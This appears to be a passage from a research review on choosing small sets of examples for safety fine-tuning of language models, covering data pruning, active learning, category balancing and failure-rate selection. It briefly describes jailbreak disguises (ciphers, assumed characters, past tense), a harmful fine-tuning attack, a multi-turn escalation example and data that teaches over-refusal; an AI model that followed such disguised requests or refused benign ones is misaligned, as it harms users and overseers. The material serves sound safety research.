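Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch from easy to hard in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos in ten categories. They then compared ten difficulty scores on ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 categories. When trained on all of ImageNet, the network had the right category among its five best guesses for 90.85% of photos. Training on the 80% of the data chosen by the best score gave 90.66%, compared with 89.88% for a random 80%. At 60%, two of the ten scores did slightly worse than random selection. The researchers kept at least 60% of ImageNet throughout this comparison, so it provides almost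 no evidence about small budgets. However, every score made the categories more unbalanced, and they had to correct for this to keep accuracy up, which is a practical lesson for small budgets too.

Later theory supports the switch. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) studies rules that either keep or drop each example. It proves that a slightly modified "keep hard" rule is optimal when there are many examples relative to the input dimension, and that "keep easy" is optimal when there are few. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives similar transitions for a selector that makes mistakes, and uses them to explain why small curated sets of mathematics problems have sometimes worked better than much larger ones.

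One of Sorscher and colleagues' experiments raises probably the most important doubt about applying the theory to safety fine-tuning of language models, which always starts from a pre-trained model. They took an image network already trained on a large general collection and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Training on only 10% of the photos, selected by difficulty, worked as well as or better than training on all of them. A pre-trained model may already have learned the basics that easy examples teach, in which case the budget would have to be much smaller before examples counted as scarce.

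### Why ranking by difficulty fails at high pruning rates

In *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) used real image data to look for the cause of the failure. They used several difficulty scores, including the forgetting score, which counts how often a network gets an example wrong after getting it right earlier in training. Easy examples tend to be in the crowded parts of the data, where most test images also are. Removing the easiest 30% leaves plenty of easy examples, but removing the easiest 90% can empty the crowded regions, so that the network trains almost entirely on unusual and mislabelled images.

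They measured coverage as the average distance from a test image to the nearest kept image, so a lower figure means better coverage. At a pruning rate of 30%, the figure was 0.492 for keeping the hardest examples and 0.496 for random selection, which is practically the same. At 90%, it was 0.631 for the hardest examples and 0.589 for random selection. This kind of coverage, called pool coverage in the rest of this section, describes only where the chosen examples lie. It differs from coverage of the kinds of unwanted behaviour, which a developer can measure only after training.

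Their remedy, Coverage-centric Coreset Selection (CCS), spreads the budget over all levels of difficulty except the very top:

1. Score every example for difficulty.
2. Discard a fixed share of the hardest examples, many of which may be mislabelled.
3. Divide the remaining range of scores into 50 bands of equal width.
4. Give each band an equal part of the budget. If a band has too few examples, take them all and share what is left among the other bands.
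5. Within each band, choose at random.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the difficulty score is the forgetting score. The second and third rows rank by difficulty alone.

| Selection method | 30% removed | 70% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.33 | 90.94 | 87.98 | 79.04 |
| Remove easiest first | 95.36 | 90.56 | 62.74 | 34.03 |
| Remove hardest first | 91.50 | 85.62 | 80.98 | 80.62 |
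| Difficulty bands only | 95.23 | 90.78 | 81.82 | 59.35 |
| CCS | 95.40 | 92.97 | 90.93 | 85.7 |

Removing the hardest first is the "keep easy" rule, and it isn't impressive on its own. It loses to random selection until only 10% of the data is left, and even there it wins by only 1.6 points. Doubling the number of easy photos from 5,000 to 10,000 adds less than half a point, presumably because the additional ones closely resemble those already in the set. CCS gains much more, 6.7 points over random, by combining the two partial remedies. (Random selection needs no tuning, whereas Zheng and colleagues searched for the best share of hard examples to discard. At a pruning rate of 90% it was 30% of the dataset.)

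*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) similarly argues that difficulty scores in general are unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less. Scoring also takes computation. For CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues trained a network on the entire dataset for 200 passes to get the forgetting scores. *SubZeroCore* (2025) chooses examples for pool coverage and density, without training a network to score them.

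### Budgets of a few labels per category

Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is still 5,000 photos, and active learning researchers have studied far smaller budgets. In active learning, the developer starts with unlabelled examples and chooses which ones to send to an annotator, usually in several rounds with retraining in between. Traditionally, the developer picks the examples that the current model is least certain about. With only a few labels per category, this often performs about the same as random selection or worse.

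Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain the failure with a model of two regions, one easier to learn than the other. In their worked example, 80% of inputs fall in the easy region. With $m_1$ labels there and $m_2$ in the hard region, the error is

$$E = 0.8\,e^{-m_1} + 0.2\,e^{-0.1\,m_2}$$

At the start, a label in the easy region reduces the error 40 times as fast as one in the hard region (0.8 against 0.02 per label). After a random draw of ten labels, eight of them easy, the error in the easy region has nearly vanished, and another hard label reduces the error about 61 times as fast as another easy one. With random draws in that proportion, hard labels become the better choice after about 4.7 labels. Real tasks will switch at very different sizes, but for the same reason, which is that easy inputs are common and quick to learn, so they come first.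 The model assumes that labels in one region don't reduce the error in the other. This is doubtful for refusals, since learning to decline plain requests for phishing emails probably helps with disguised ones too.

Estimating certainty from a handful of labels is unreliable, so their algorithm, TypiClust, looks for typical examples instead:

1. Compute an embedding of every example, using a network trained without labels.
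2. Group the embeddings into as many clusters as there will be labels after this round.
3. Set aside clusters that already contain a labelled example, and take the largest of the rest, one for each new label.
4. From each of these clusters, choose the example with the highest typicality, $\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert x-x_i\rVert\right)^{-1}$, where $x_1,\dots,x_K$ are its $K$ nearest neighbours and $K$ is normally 20.

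With ten CIFAR-10 labels chosen by TypiClust, a network that also learned from the unlabelled photos reached 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 points above random selection. Part of this gap arises because ten random photos cover only about 6.5 of the ten categories on average, and a classifier can't learn the name of a category missing from its labels. But TypiClust also beat random draws that were balanced across categories, so typicality mattered as well. In further tests, random examples from each cluster did worse than typical ones, and so did typical examples chosen without clustering.

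Refusals should benefit less from this than image classification does, because a model that refuses requests about fraud can give the same kind of answer to a request about weapons, even if it has seen no example of one. A classifier with no labelled photo of a ship can't reuse an answer it learned for another class.

Hacohen and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty sampling would work better with more accurate estimates of uncertainty. They trained a network on all the labels in CIFAR-10 and used its confidence to pick uncertain photos. These photos gave even worse results than the ones chosen by ordinary uncertainty sampling. At these budgets, uncertain examples are a poor choice even when a developer can identify them accurately.

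Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, start from pool coverage. Their algorithm, ProbCover, draws a ball of fixed radius $\delta$ around each example and tries to include as many examples as possible in the chosen balls:

1. Compute embeddings as in TypiClust.
2. Choose the radius by clustering the embeddings and finding the largest $\delta$ at which at least 95% of balls contain examples from only one cluster.
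3. For each example, count the uncovered examples within distance $\delta$.
4. Choose the example with the highest count, mark everything in its ball as covered, and repeat the count until the budget is spent.

ProbCover selects examples greedily on a submodular score, so the 63% guarantee applies to the number of examples covered. Its fixed radius makes it suitable for small budgets. An older method called Coreset instead covers every example and makes the radius as small as it can. Suppose a pool contains six prompts about phishing, three about burglary, and one in garbled text that lies far from the rest. With a budget of two, Coreset has to take the garbled prompt, because covering it from any other prompt would require a huge radius. ProbCover takes one phishing prompt and one burglary prompt, and leaves the garbled prompt uncovered.

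Yehuda and colleagues justify the method with a bound for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest chosen example:

$$\text{error} \le (1-\text{covered share}) + (1-\text{purity})$$

Purity is the probability that all the examples within distance $\delta$ of a random example share its label. A larger $\delta$ covers more of the data but lowers purity. Safety data can have low purity, as with the earlier prompts about killing a neighbour and killing a Python process. Step 2 would not detect this because it uses clusters in place of labels, and both prompts would probably fall in the same cluster.

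ProbCover is also very sensitive to the radius, according to Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*. They replaced the sharp edge of the ball with a similarity that fades with distance, in a method called MaxHerding. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, then extended it to budgets of any size. Over $n$ unlabelled examples, the score of a set $S$ is

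$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} U(x_j)\,\max_{s\in S}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_j-s\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $U(x_j)$ is the model's uncertainty about $x_j$ and the exponential is high if some chosen example lies close to it. Each round has four steps:

1. Train on part of the labelled data. Use the rest to choose a temperature, a number that flattens or sharpens the model's predicted probabilities, so that its confidence matches its accuracy.
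2. Set the radius $\sigma$ to the smallest distance between any two labelled examples.
3. Add, one at a time, the examples that raise the score most.
4. Label them and go back to step 1.

With few labels the model is poor, so the temperature is high and the uncertainty $U$ is nearly the same everywhere. Differences in score then come only from pool coverage. As labels accumulate, the radius $\sigma$ shrinks until each example covers little besides itself, and the most uncertain examples score highest. On several image datasets, the method did as well as or better than the alternatives at nearly every budget. With a fixed temperature and radius, it did worse than MaxHerding at small budgets and worse than uncertainty sampling at large ones.

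A gradual rule like this removes the need to decide in advance whether a budget counts as small. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes a test for deciding this, SelectAL, but the test requires repeated training runs, and Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland got very inconsistent results when they tried to reproduce it.

### Instruction tuning and the random baseline

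All of these experiments used images. For language models, the closest large body of evidence concerns instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good answers. Interest in small sets grew after LIMA (2023), in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People preferred such models to ones trained on noisier datasets ten times larger. Because the larger datasets came from a different source, this result left open whether an automatic method could beat a random draw from the same pool.

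Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them, and averaged the scores. They repeated this with a much larger pool.

| Method for choosing 10,000 examples | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
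| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The first row selects the highest-loss examples, which the original model predicts worst, so it is the "keep hard" rule. It trails random selection by 6.7 points, and by more with the larger pool, which offers more extreme examples. Ivison and colleagues didn't test the lowest-loss examples, so the table is evidence against choosing hard examples but doesn't show that choosing easy ones works. Balancing the random draw across sources gained 1.3 points with the smaller pool and required no scoring.

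Unlike difficulty ranking, RDS+ compares the model's hidden states for each candidate with those for sample questions from the target test, then takes the closest candidates for each question in turn. It therefore needs tens to hundreds of examples of what the model will face, and its advantage comes from using this information about the target.

More recently, *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) found that even this advantage depends on the budget and the candidate pool. It compared methods of this kind with random selection at budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples. Targeted selection often won at the smallest budgets, but random subsets caught up as the budgets grew and sometimes came out ahead. The ranking of the methods also changed with a different candidate pool, and in some cases even the best selection did no better than the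 model without fine-tuning. Taking the closest examples for each sample question in turn worked well at small budgets, but taking the closest examples overall consistently did badly, probably because they clustered around a few of the questions.

Other reported gains are modest. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports improvements of about 1% to 3% over the best competing method with 10,000 examples. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) beats random selection with 8,192 examples, but only slightly when the pool resembles the target data. *Chasing Random* (2024) finds that methods that win in one setup can lose to random selection in another, and that choosing the examples often takes more resources than fine-tuning on the full dataset.

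Selecting examples can take much more computation than training on them. Ivison and colleagues estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model without training takes two. If all examples are equally long, scoring a pool of 40,000 by running the model once on each takes about 33 times as much computation as training on 200 of them for two passes. This is still modest in absolute terms, about the same as training on 6,700 examples for two passes, and a developer whose main expense is expert time can easily justify it. Gradient methods take more computation. LESS, which Ivison and colleagues also tested, computes gradients three times for every candidate, which takes about nine times as much computation as a single scoring run. This was more than they could manage for the pool of 5.8 million. Nayak and colleagues found that a model with only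 135 million parameters can choose examples for a larger one, which greatly reduces the computation needed.

The delay from selecting examples adds up when selection is repeated during training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an uncertainty-based method for choosing preference pairs. Each round took about 20 times as long as with random selection, and the method did not consistently increase how often judges preferred the model's answers.

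### The prediction for a small safety budget

These results suggest that a developer choosing tens to a few hundred refusal examples should start with typical, easy ones and spread them over the pool. For example, a developer with a budget of 100 refusals and a pool of 5,000 harmful prompts could group the prompts into 100 clusters and take the most typical prompt from each. They would choose a plain request for a phishing email before the same request written in cipher. Spreading the examples out matters as much as choosing easy ones, because choosing 100 easy prompts about phishing would repeat the mistake of the "keep easy" rule on CIFAR-10.

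As with log-determinant selection, the developer should first drop the prompts that the model already refuses, or weight each prompt by how often the model answers it harmfully. Weighting would give the Uncertainty Herding score with this failure rate in place of uncertainty. "Easy" then means typical of the requests that the model still answers harmfully.

The prediction is most likely to fail if pre-training has already taught the model the basics of refusal. Even 100 examples would then count as a large budget, and harder prompts would be the better choice. Experiments that fine-tune on hard safety prompts can determine which case applies. If the theory for scarce data holds, hard prompts should do worse than randomly chosen ones at the smallest budgets and better only as the budget grows.

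## Selecting for diversity across kinds of harm

Several research groups have used real safety data to test the advice to spread out a small budget, usually by sorting the candidate pool into kinds of harm and taking some examples of each. The results favour spreading at budgets of around 100 to 150 examples, though part of the gain comes from choosing better answers, not more varied prompts.

### What a random draw misses

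Suppose requests about nerve agents make up 1% of the pool. A random draw of 100 examples contains none of them with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With a draw of 50, the probability is 61%, and the developer needs about 300 examples to get it below 5%. If ten kinds of harm each make up 1% of the pool, a draw of 100 leaves out an average of 3.7 of them.

Real collections of harmful requests are uneven. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) sorted six of them into 14 categories and found most of the requests in a few, such as violent crime, non-violent crime and sexual content. They also sorted the requests into 100 finer kinds of intent and computed the entropy, which is higher when the kinds are more evenly represented. The six collections scored between 5.08 and 5.56 bits, the same as collections spread evenly over only 34 to 47 kinds.

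Leaving a category of harm out of the fine-tuning data matters only if the model doesn't learn to refuse those requests from examples in other categories. A model trained to refuse phishing and burglary requests may well refuse to help with nerve agents too.

### Four ways to spread the budget

Equal sampling needs a category label for every example:

1. Label the pool. A language model can do this from written definitions of each kind of harm.
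2. Divide the budget by the number of categories.
3. Draw that many examples at random from each category.
4. If a category has too few, take them all and share the remainder among the others.

With 14 categories and a budget of 100 examples, an equal split gives each category seven examples and leaves two to assign. If nerve agents have their own category, they get seven examples instead of the one expected from random sampling, while a category that makes up 30% of the pool drops from 30 to seven. This is a good trade if the model learns most of what it needs from the first few refusals in a category, but not if the common category is also what most users ask about and the model needs many examples of it.

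Prototype selection also starts from labels, but it replaces the random draw in step 3 with the examples nearest the category's centre. The centre is the average embedding,

$$\bar v_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d\in D_c}E(d)$$

where $D_c$ is the set of examples in category $c$ and $E(d)$ is the embedding of example $d$. The developer ranks the category's examples by cosine similarity to $\bar v_c$ and takes the top few. These are typical examples, like the ones TypiClust chooses. But TypiClust takes one example from each of many clusters, whereas prototype selection takes several from the middle of the same category, and the seven fraud examples nearest the centre could all be phishing emails to bank customers.

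k-centre selection doesn't use labels. Like Coreset, it covers every example in the pool with the smallest possible radius. The usual algorithm is greedy:

1. Choose any example to start.
2. For every other example, find the distance to the nearest chosen one.
3. Add the example for which that distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

The largest remaining distance, $r$, is at most twice the best achievable. The $k$ chosen examples and the one still farthest from them are all at least $r$ apart from one another. With any other choice of $k$ examples, two of these $k+1$ must share the same nearest chosen example, and at least one of the two is then $r/2$ or more away from it. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) picks test prompts for models that take images and text by combining the distance in step 2 with a measure of how evenly the chosen set covers the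 harm categories.

Facility location looks at the average example instead of the worst-served one. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses close to customers. The score of a set $S$ drawn from the pool $D$ is

$$f(S)=\sum_{i\in D}\max_{s\in S}\,\mathrm{sim}(i,s)$$

and the developer repeatedly adds whichever example raises it most. With non-negative similarities, this score is submodular and never falls, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection applies. MaxHerding is one version of it.

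In the earlier pool of six phishing prompts, three burglary prompts and one in garbled text, k-centre picks the garbled prompt, as Coreset did, but facility location doesn't. Suppose similarity is 0.9 between different prompts on the same topic, 0.2 between phishing and burglary prompts, and 0 between the garbled prompt and everything else. With a budget of two, facility location picks a phishing prompt first, for a score of 6.1. A burglary prompt would then add 2.2 and the garbled one only 1, so it picks a burglary prompt second.

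Now suppose the tenth prompt is the pool's only request about nerve agents. The numbers could be the same, but k-centre would now give the better selection. Neither the determinant nor embedding distance distinguishes a rare harm from noise, which is the main argument for labels.

Facility location can also neglect a rare harm in a much larger pool. Suppose 600 of 1,000 prompts concern fraud and ten concern nerve agents. Selecting a second fraud prompt that raises similarity from 0.90 to 0.95 for half of the fraud prompts adds 15 to the score, but selecting the first nerve-agent prompt adds only about 7. One remedy is to give each labelled category its share of the budget and run facility location within each category.

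### Balanced refusals against random draws

Pham and colleagues compared the two label-based methods with the random draws reported earlier for Llama 2 7B. Each training set combined 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset with safety examples chosen from the 2,483 that Bianchi and colleagues released.

They first asked which type of example works best. They used the WildGuard classifier to sort the pool into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it.

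| Request | Answer | Example from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | Asked for steps to steal from Starbucks, the answer declines |
| Harmful | Complies safely | Asked for religious customs that others find intolerable, the answer discusses them with care |
| Harmless | Refuses | Asked about the laws on store robbery in Kentucky, the answer warns that robbery is a crime |
| Harmless | Complies | Asked to demonstrate cooking, the answer offers to help |

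Pham and colleagues added 50 random examples of one type at a time and repeated this ten times. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most, and helpfulness scores stayed about the same. The examples in the third row directly teach over-refusal, which should concern anyone who uses a public safety dataset without reading it.

A language model then assigned each example to one or more harm categories, using definitions from BeaverTails, a large dataset of labelled questions and answers. The table gives the mean harm score, out of 4, on 700 harmful prompts. This score was 2.37 without any safety data. The prototype column comes from single runs because that method always picks the same examples.

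| Safety examples | Random | Equal categories | Equal categories, refusals only | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 | 1.52 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.81 |
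| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 0.60 |

Category-balanced refusals have a lower average than randomly selected ones at every budget, but the intervals are clearly separated only at 100 and 150 examples. At 150, the attack success rate on disguised prompts was also lower, at 20.4% compared with 27.4% for random selection. Based on interpolation between the rows, a developer would need about 205 random examples to match 150 balanced refusals. Saving about 55 examples is worthwhile if a specialist has to check each one, but matters little if a model writes them for a fraction of a cent each.

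Balancing the categories accounts for only part of the gain. At 100 examples, balancing lowers the harm score by 0.02, and restricting the draw to refusals lowers it by another 0.23. At 150 examples, the reductions are 0.16 and 0.13, respectively. The table has no column for refusals chosen at random, so it's unclear how much balancing would add after filtering for refusals. That filtering takes one pass with a classifier and is the obvious first step.

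The prototype column fits the prediction from data pruning surprisingly well. Typical examples beat random ones by 0.32 at 100 examples and by 0.25 at 150, match them at 250, and do worse at 350, 500 and 1,000. The attack success rates follow the same pattern. Redundancy would explain this, because a budget of 1,000 over 14 categories takes about 70 examples from the middle of each, but single runs can't confirm it.

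Balanced refusals also gave a lower average harm score than random selection on four other models, at both 50 and 100 examples, though the difference was only 0.02 for Mistral at 100. These scores are averaged over all the test prompts, so they don't show whether the rare categories were the ones that improved. A test of coverage would need a separate score for each kind of harm.

According to the abstract, adding 0.05% more training data reduces harm by up to 41%. The published version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), repeats both figures. But 0.05% of 20,000 is ten examples, and the smallest budget in the experiments was 50. The 41% matches a run with 100 examples, which is 0.5%, so the abstract probably has a misplaced decimal point.

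That run used a variant that assigns categories by similarity to BeaverTails examples and keeps the closest refusals in each. It lowered the score from 2.37 to 1.39. With 150 examples, the same method did slightly worse, at 1.44, which suggests that the 1.39 was partly luck. The 41% reduction is also relative to a model with no safety data. Against that same baseline, 100 random examples give a 22% reduction, and 100 category-balanced refusals, averaged over repeated draws, give 33%.

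### STAR-1 and the order of the filters

Wang and colleagues built diversity into STAR-1, their set of 1,000 examples for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and cut them down in stages:

1. They removed near-duplicates by shared word sequences, by similarity of vocabulary and by similarity of embeddings. The same checks removed requests that resembled the test questions. This left 40,961.
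2. GPT-4o assigned each request to one or more of eight harm categories. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer for each, with the safety policy for that category in front of it.
3. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10 for safety, for use of the relevant policy and for sound reasoning. Only examples with three perfect scores stayed in, which left 2,368.
4. They removed examples from over-represented sources and categories, one at a time, until 1,000 remained.

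Step 4 gives each example a discard score based on $p_s$, the share of the current set that comes from the same source, and $p_c$, the share in the same harm category. The score is $p_s\,p_c$ when both shares are at least average and 0 otherwise. Suppose 800 of the 2,368 examples come from one source and 900 concern criminal behaviour. An example in both groups scores $0.34 \times 0.38$, or about 0.13, and is an early candidate for removal. An example in a rare category scores 0 and stays, even if it comes from the biggest source.

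The final set is more even across categories than the pool but not uniform, because the quality filter comes first. If a category has few perfect-scoring answers, the later selection step can't add more. A developer who cares about a rare harm could reverse the order by setting a quota for each category and taking the best-scoring examples within it, though some of those answers would be weaker.

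On five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, training on STAR-1 raised the share of safe answers by 40 points on average. The smallest model gained 54.5 points and the largest 27.7. Reasoning accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average, with individual models ranging from a loss of 3.0 to a gain of 1.3. Some of that variation is noise, since one of the five reasoning tests has only 30 questions, and two of them account for 1.3 of the 3.0 points that the 7-billion-parameter model lost.

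These gains are weak evidence about the effect of selection, because Wang and colleagues did not train on a random 1,000 examples from their pool of 40,961. Their nearest comparison used 1,000 lower-scoring examples from the pool, with an average score of 7.7. The 7-billion-parameter model gave 83.9% safe answers after training on that set and 93.3% after training on STAR-1, with practically the same reasoning accuracy. But a set chosen for its lower scores isn't a random baseline, and the scores rate the answers, not the prompts. They also did not compare the balanced 1,000 with a random 1,000 from the 2,368 examples that passed the quality filter, a comparison that would isolate the effect of diversity.

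Another of their tests suggests that the form of the answer can matter more than the choice of prompt. When they deleted the reasoning from the same 1,000 examples, the share of safe answers from three reasoning models fell by an average of 18.5 percentage points, while ordinary chat models did better without the reasoning. A developer should decide what a good answer looks like for their model before working on which prompts to include.

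### Diversity without harm categories

Fourteen categories are coarse, since "fraud" covers everything from fake invoices to romance scams. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, divided prompts much more finely using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that breaks a model's hidden states into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable topic, such as biological weapons or legal loopholes. They kept the features that were active more often on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. Then they chose prompts greedily, each time taking the one that added the most new features per word. Dividing by the number of words counters the bias towards long texts that also affects FisherSFT.

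They used five methods to choose sets of 1,200 examples from the 26,311 in one of the TRIDENT datasets, and trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on each set. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on plain and disguised requests from one benchmark, and the mean over all six tests.

| How the 1,200 were chosen | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Mean of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.0 | 24.3 | 13.1 |
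| Representatives of embedding clusters | 7.5 | 24.4 | 12.2 |
| Most features | 9.3 | 16.9 | 10.9 |
| Most features per word | 6.4 | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Fewest features | 6.8 | 26.4 | 13.2 |

Clustering barely improved on random selection, and selecting for features covered per word lowered the mean by 4.2 points. Li and colleagues suggest that cluster representatives miss rare cases because they are typical by design. They also suggest that embeddings partly reflect vocabulary and subject matter unrelated to safety. In a related selection, 1,200 chosen examples covered 91.7% of the features that a language model had labelled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for 1,200 random examples.

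The last row casts some doubt on this account. The set deliberately chosen to cover as few features as possible matched random selection on average and beat it on three of the six tests. If covering more features makes a model safer, that set should have done clearly worse. Some other property of the chosen prompts may explain part of the gain. The comparison also has no repeated runs and no measure of over-refusal.

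In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured diversity with the log-determinant and found that how much it helps depends on the training method. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on mathematics problems and added harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data, as an attacker might. To counter these, they used safety examples equal to 3% of the fine-tuning data, with a training method that corrects the parameters whenever the model's loss on the safety examples rises too high. With this correction, the average attack success rate was 15.85% for randomly chosen safety examples, 16.51% for those most similar to the fine-tuning data, and 9.45% for examples that were both similar to that data and varied.

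Under ordinary fine-tuning, the benefit disappeared. The varied set gave 74.90%, the most similar examples gave 74.62%, and a baseline that mixed in 3% at random gave 73.59%. Few developers will face an attack this severe, but the result suggests that a selection method may not give the same gain under a different training method.

### What harm categories leave out

A set of 100 examples balanced across 14 kinds of harm can still consist entirely of short English questions. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested models whose safety training used only languages with plentiful data. On harmful prompts from one translated benchmark, the attack success rate was 1.16% for Gemma-2-9B and 5.88% for Qwen3-8B. On another multilingual test, it was 23.39% for Qwen3-8B. How far refusals carry over between languages therefore depends a lot on the model and the test, so a developer has to measure it.

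*LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, measures the loss of refusals as $1 - R_L/R_{EN}$, where $R_L$ and $R_{EN}$ are the refusal rates for matched prompts in language $L$ and in English. If a model refuses 90% of the English prompts and 63% of the same prompts in Hausa, it has lost 30% of its refusals. The developer should also check that the model understands Hausa, because incoherent answers lower the refusal rate too.

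Requests on the same subject can differ in style, but a burglary request in cipher has the same harm category label as a plain one. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, models learned less from questions than from instructions on the same topics. Wu and colleagues treat vocabulary, harmful intent and disguise as three separate kinds of diversity. They disguised requests with ciphers, computer code, assumed characters and the past tense. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the set with the most features did much better than a randomly chosen set on disguised requests and slightly worse on plain ones, and balancing harm categories would not control this trade-off.

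These methods are harder to apply to multi-turn conversations and tool use. A user might ask about safe doses of a sedative, then say they are a nurse, then ask how much would go unnoticed in a drink. The harm category is the same throughout, but the model has to start refusing at the third message. With tools, the harm may lie in an action, such as forwarding someone's private emails, and a written refusal doesn't help if the model has already sent them. Pham and colleagues used a pool of single requests with written answers, and Wang and colleagues included only one-turn English conversations in their test on real user chats. Their results therefore don't show whether balancing harm categories helps with longer conversations or tool use.

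Labeling all of these attributes creates more combinations than the budget can cover. Fourteen harms, five languages, four styles, single or multiple turns, and tools or no tools make 1,120 combinations. With 200 examples, a developer can instead balance each attribute separately, with 40 examples in each language, 50 in each style and about 14 for each harm, and mix them so that no language always appears with the same harm. Adding the shares for these attributes as factors in the STAR-1 discard score would do this automatically. The approach assumes that a model can combine what it learns, so that training it to refuse requests about fraud in Hausa and weapons in English also helps it refuse requests about weapons in Hausa. The developer can test this by leaving a few combinations out of training and checking the model on them.

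## Selecting the prompts the model gets wrong or is unsure about

A set of prompts can cover every kind of harm and still consist mostly of requests that the model already refuses. A developer can avoid this by choosing prompts based on how the model answers them. In experiments with about 70 to 1,200 examples, this lowered attack success more than random selection did, though over-refusal often rose. The choice of score also matters, because three common scores can each rank a different prompt first.

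### Uncertainty, disagreement and failure rate

Let $q_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives a harmful answer to prompt $x$. Active learning often considers several plausible models at once, such as copies fine-tuned on the same data in different orders. Let $\bar q(x)$ be the average of $q_\theta(x)$ over these copies, and let

$$h(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

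be the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, which is 1 bit at $q = 0.5$ and 0 when the outcome is certain. The three scores are

$$\text{uncertainty}(x) = h(\bar q(x))$$

$$\text{disagreement}(x) = h(\bar q(x)) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[h(q_\theta(x))\big]$$

$$\text{failure rate}(x) = \frac{\text{harmful answers to } x}{\text{answers sampled for } x}$$

The disagreement formula comes from *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011). Its value is high when each copy is confident but the copies contradict one another. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew the right parameters. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019) call this irreducible part aleatoric uncertainty and the reducible part epistemic uncertainty. They argue that epistemic uncertainty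 is the better guide for choosing which examples to label.

Suppose the developer has two copies of a model and three candidate prompts. The failure rate in the table pools equal numbers of answers from both copies.

| Prompt | Harmful answers, copy 1 | Harmful answers, copy 2 | Uncertainty | Disagreement | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-picking guide inside a story | 45% | 55% | **1.00** | 0.01 | 50% |
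| Phishing email in Hausa | 0% | 60% | 0.88 | **0.40** | 30% |
| Burglary plan in cipher | 85% | 95% | 0.47 | 0.02 | **90%** |

The story prompt ranks first by uncertainty, the Hausa prompt by disagreement, and the cipher prompt by failure rate. If both copies answered the cipher prompt harmfully every time, its uncertainty would fall to zero, and a developer selecting by uncertainty would skip the worst failure in the pool.

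Uncertainty and disagreement estimate how much could be learned from an unknown label, so they are a poor fit for refusals, where the correct answer is already known. Failure rate measures how often the model gets that answer wrong. Some methods compute entropy over the next token, which can also mislead. A model that always refuses may still have high token entropy because it can word a refusal in many ways.

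### The hardest half against a random half

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested selection by failure rate on two models that had already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised harmful requests and benign lookalikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in wording or form. The procedure had five steps:

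1. Sample 5,000 disguised harmful prompts and generate 64 answers to each.
2. Have three safety classifiers judge every answer, and count it as harmful if at least two of them say so.
3. Keep the prompts with a failure rate above 0 and below 1. The 8B model never failed on 2,607 prompts and always failed on five, which left 2,388.
4. Pair each remaining prompt with one of the model's own safe answers, chosen at random.
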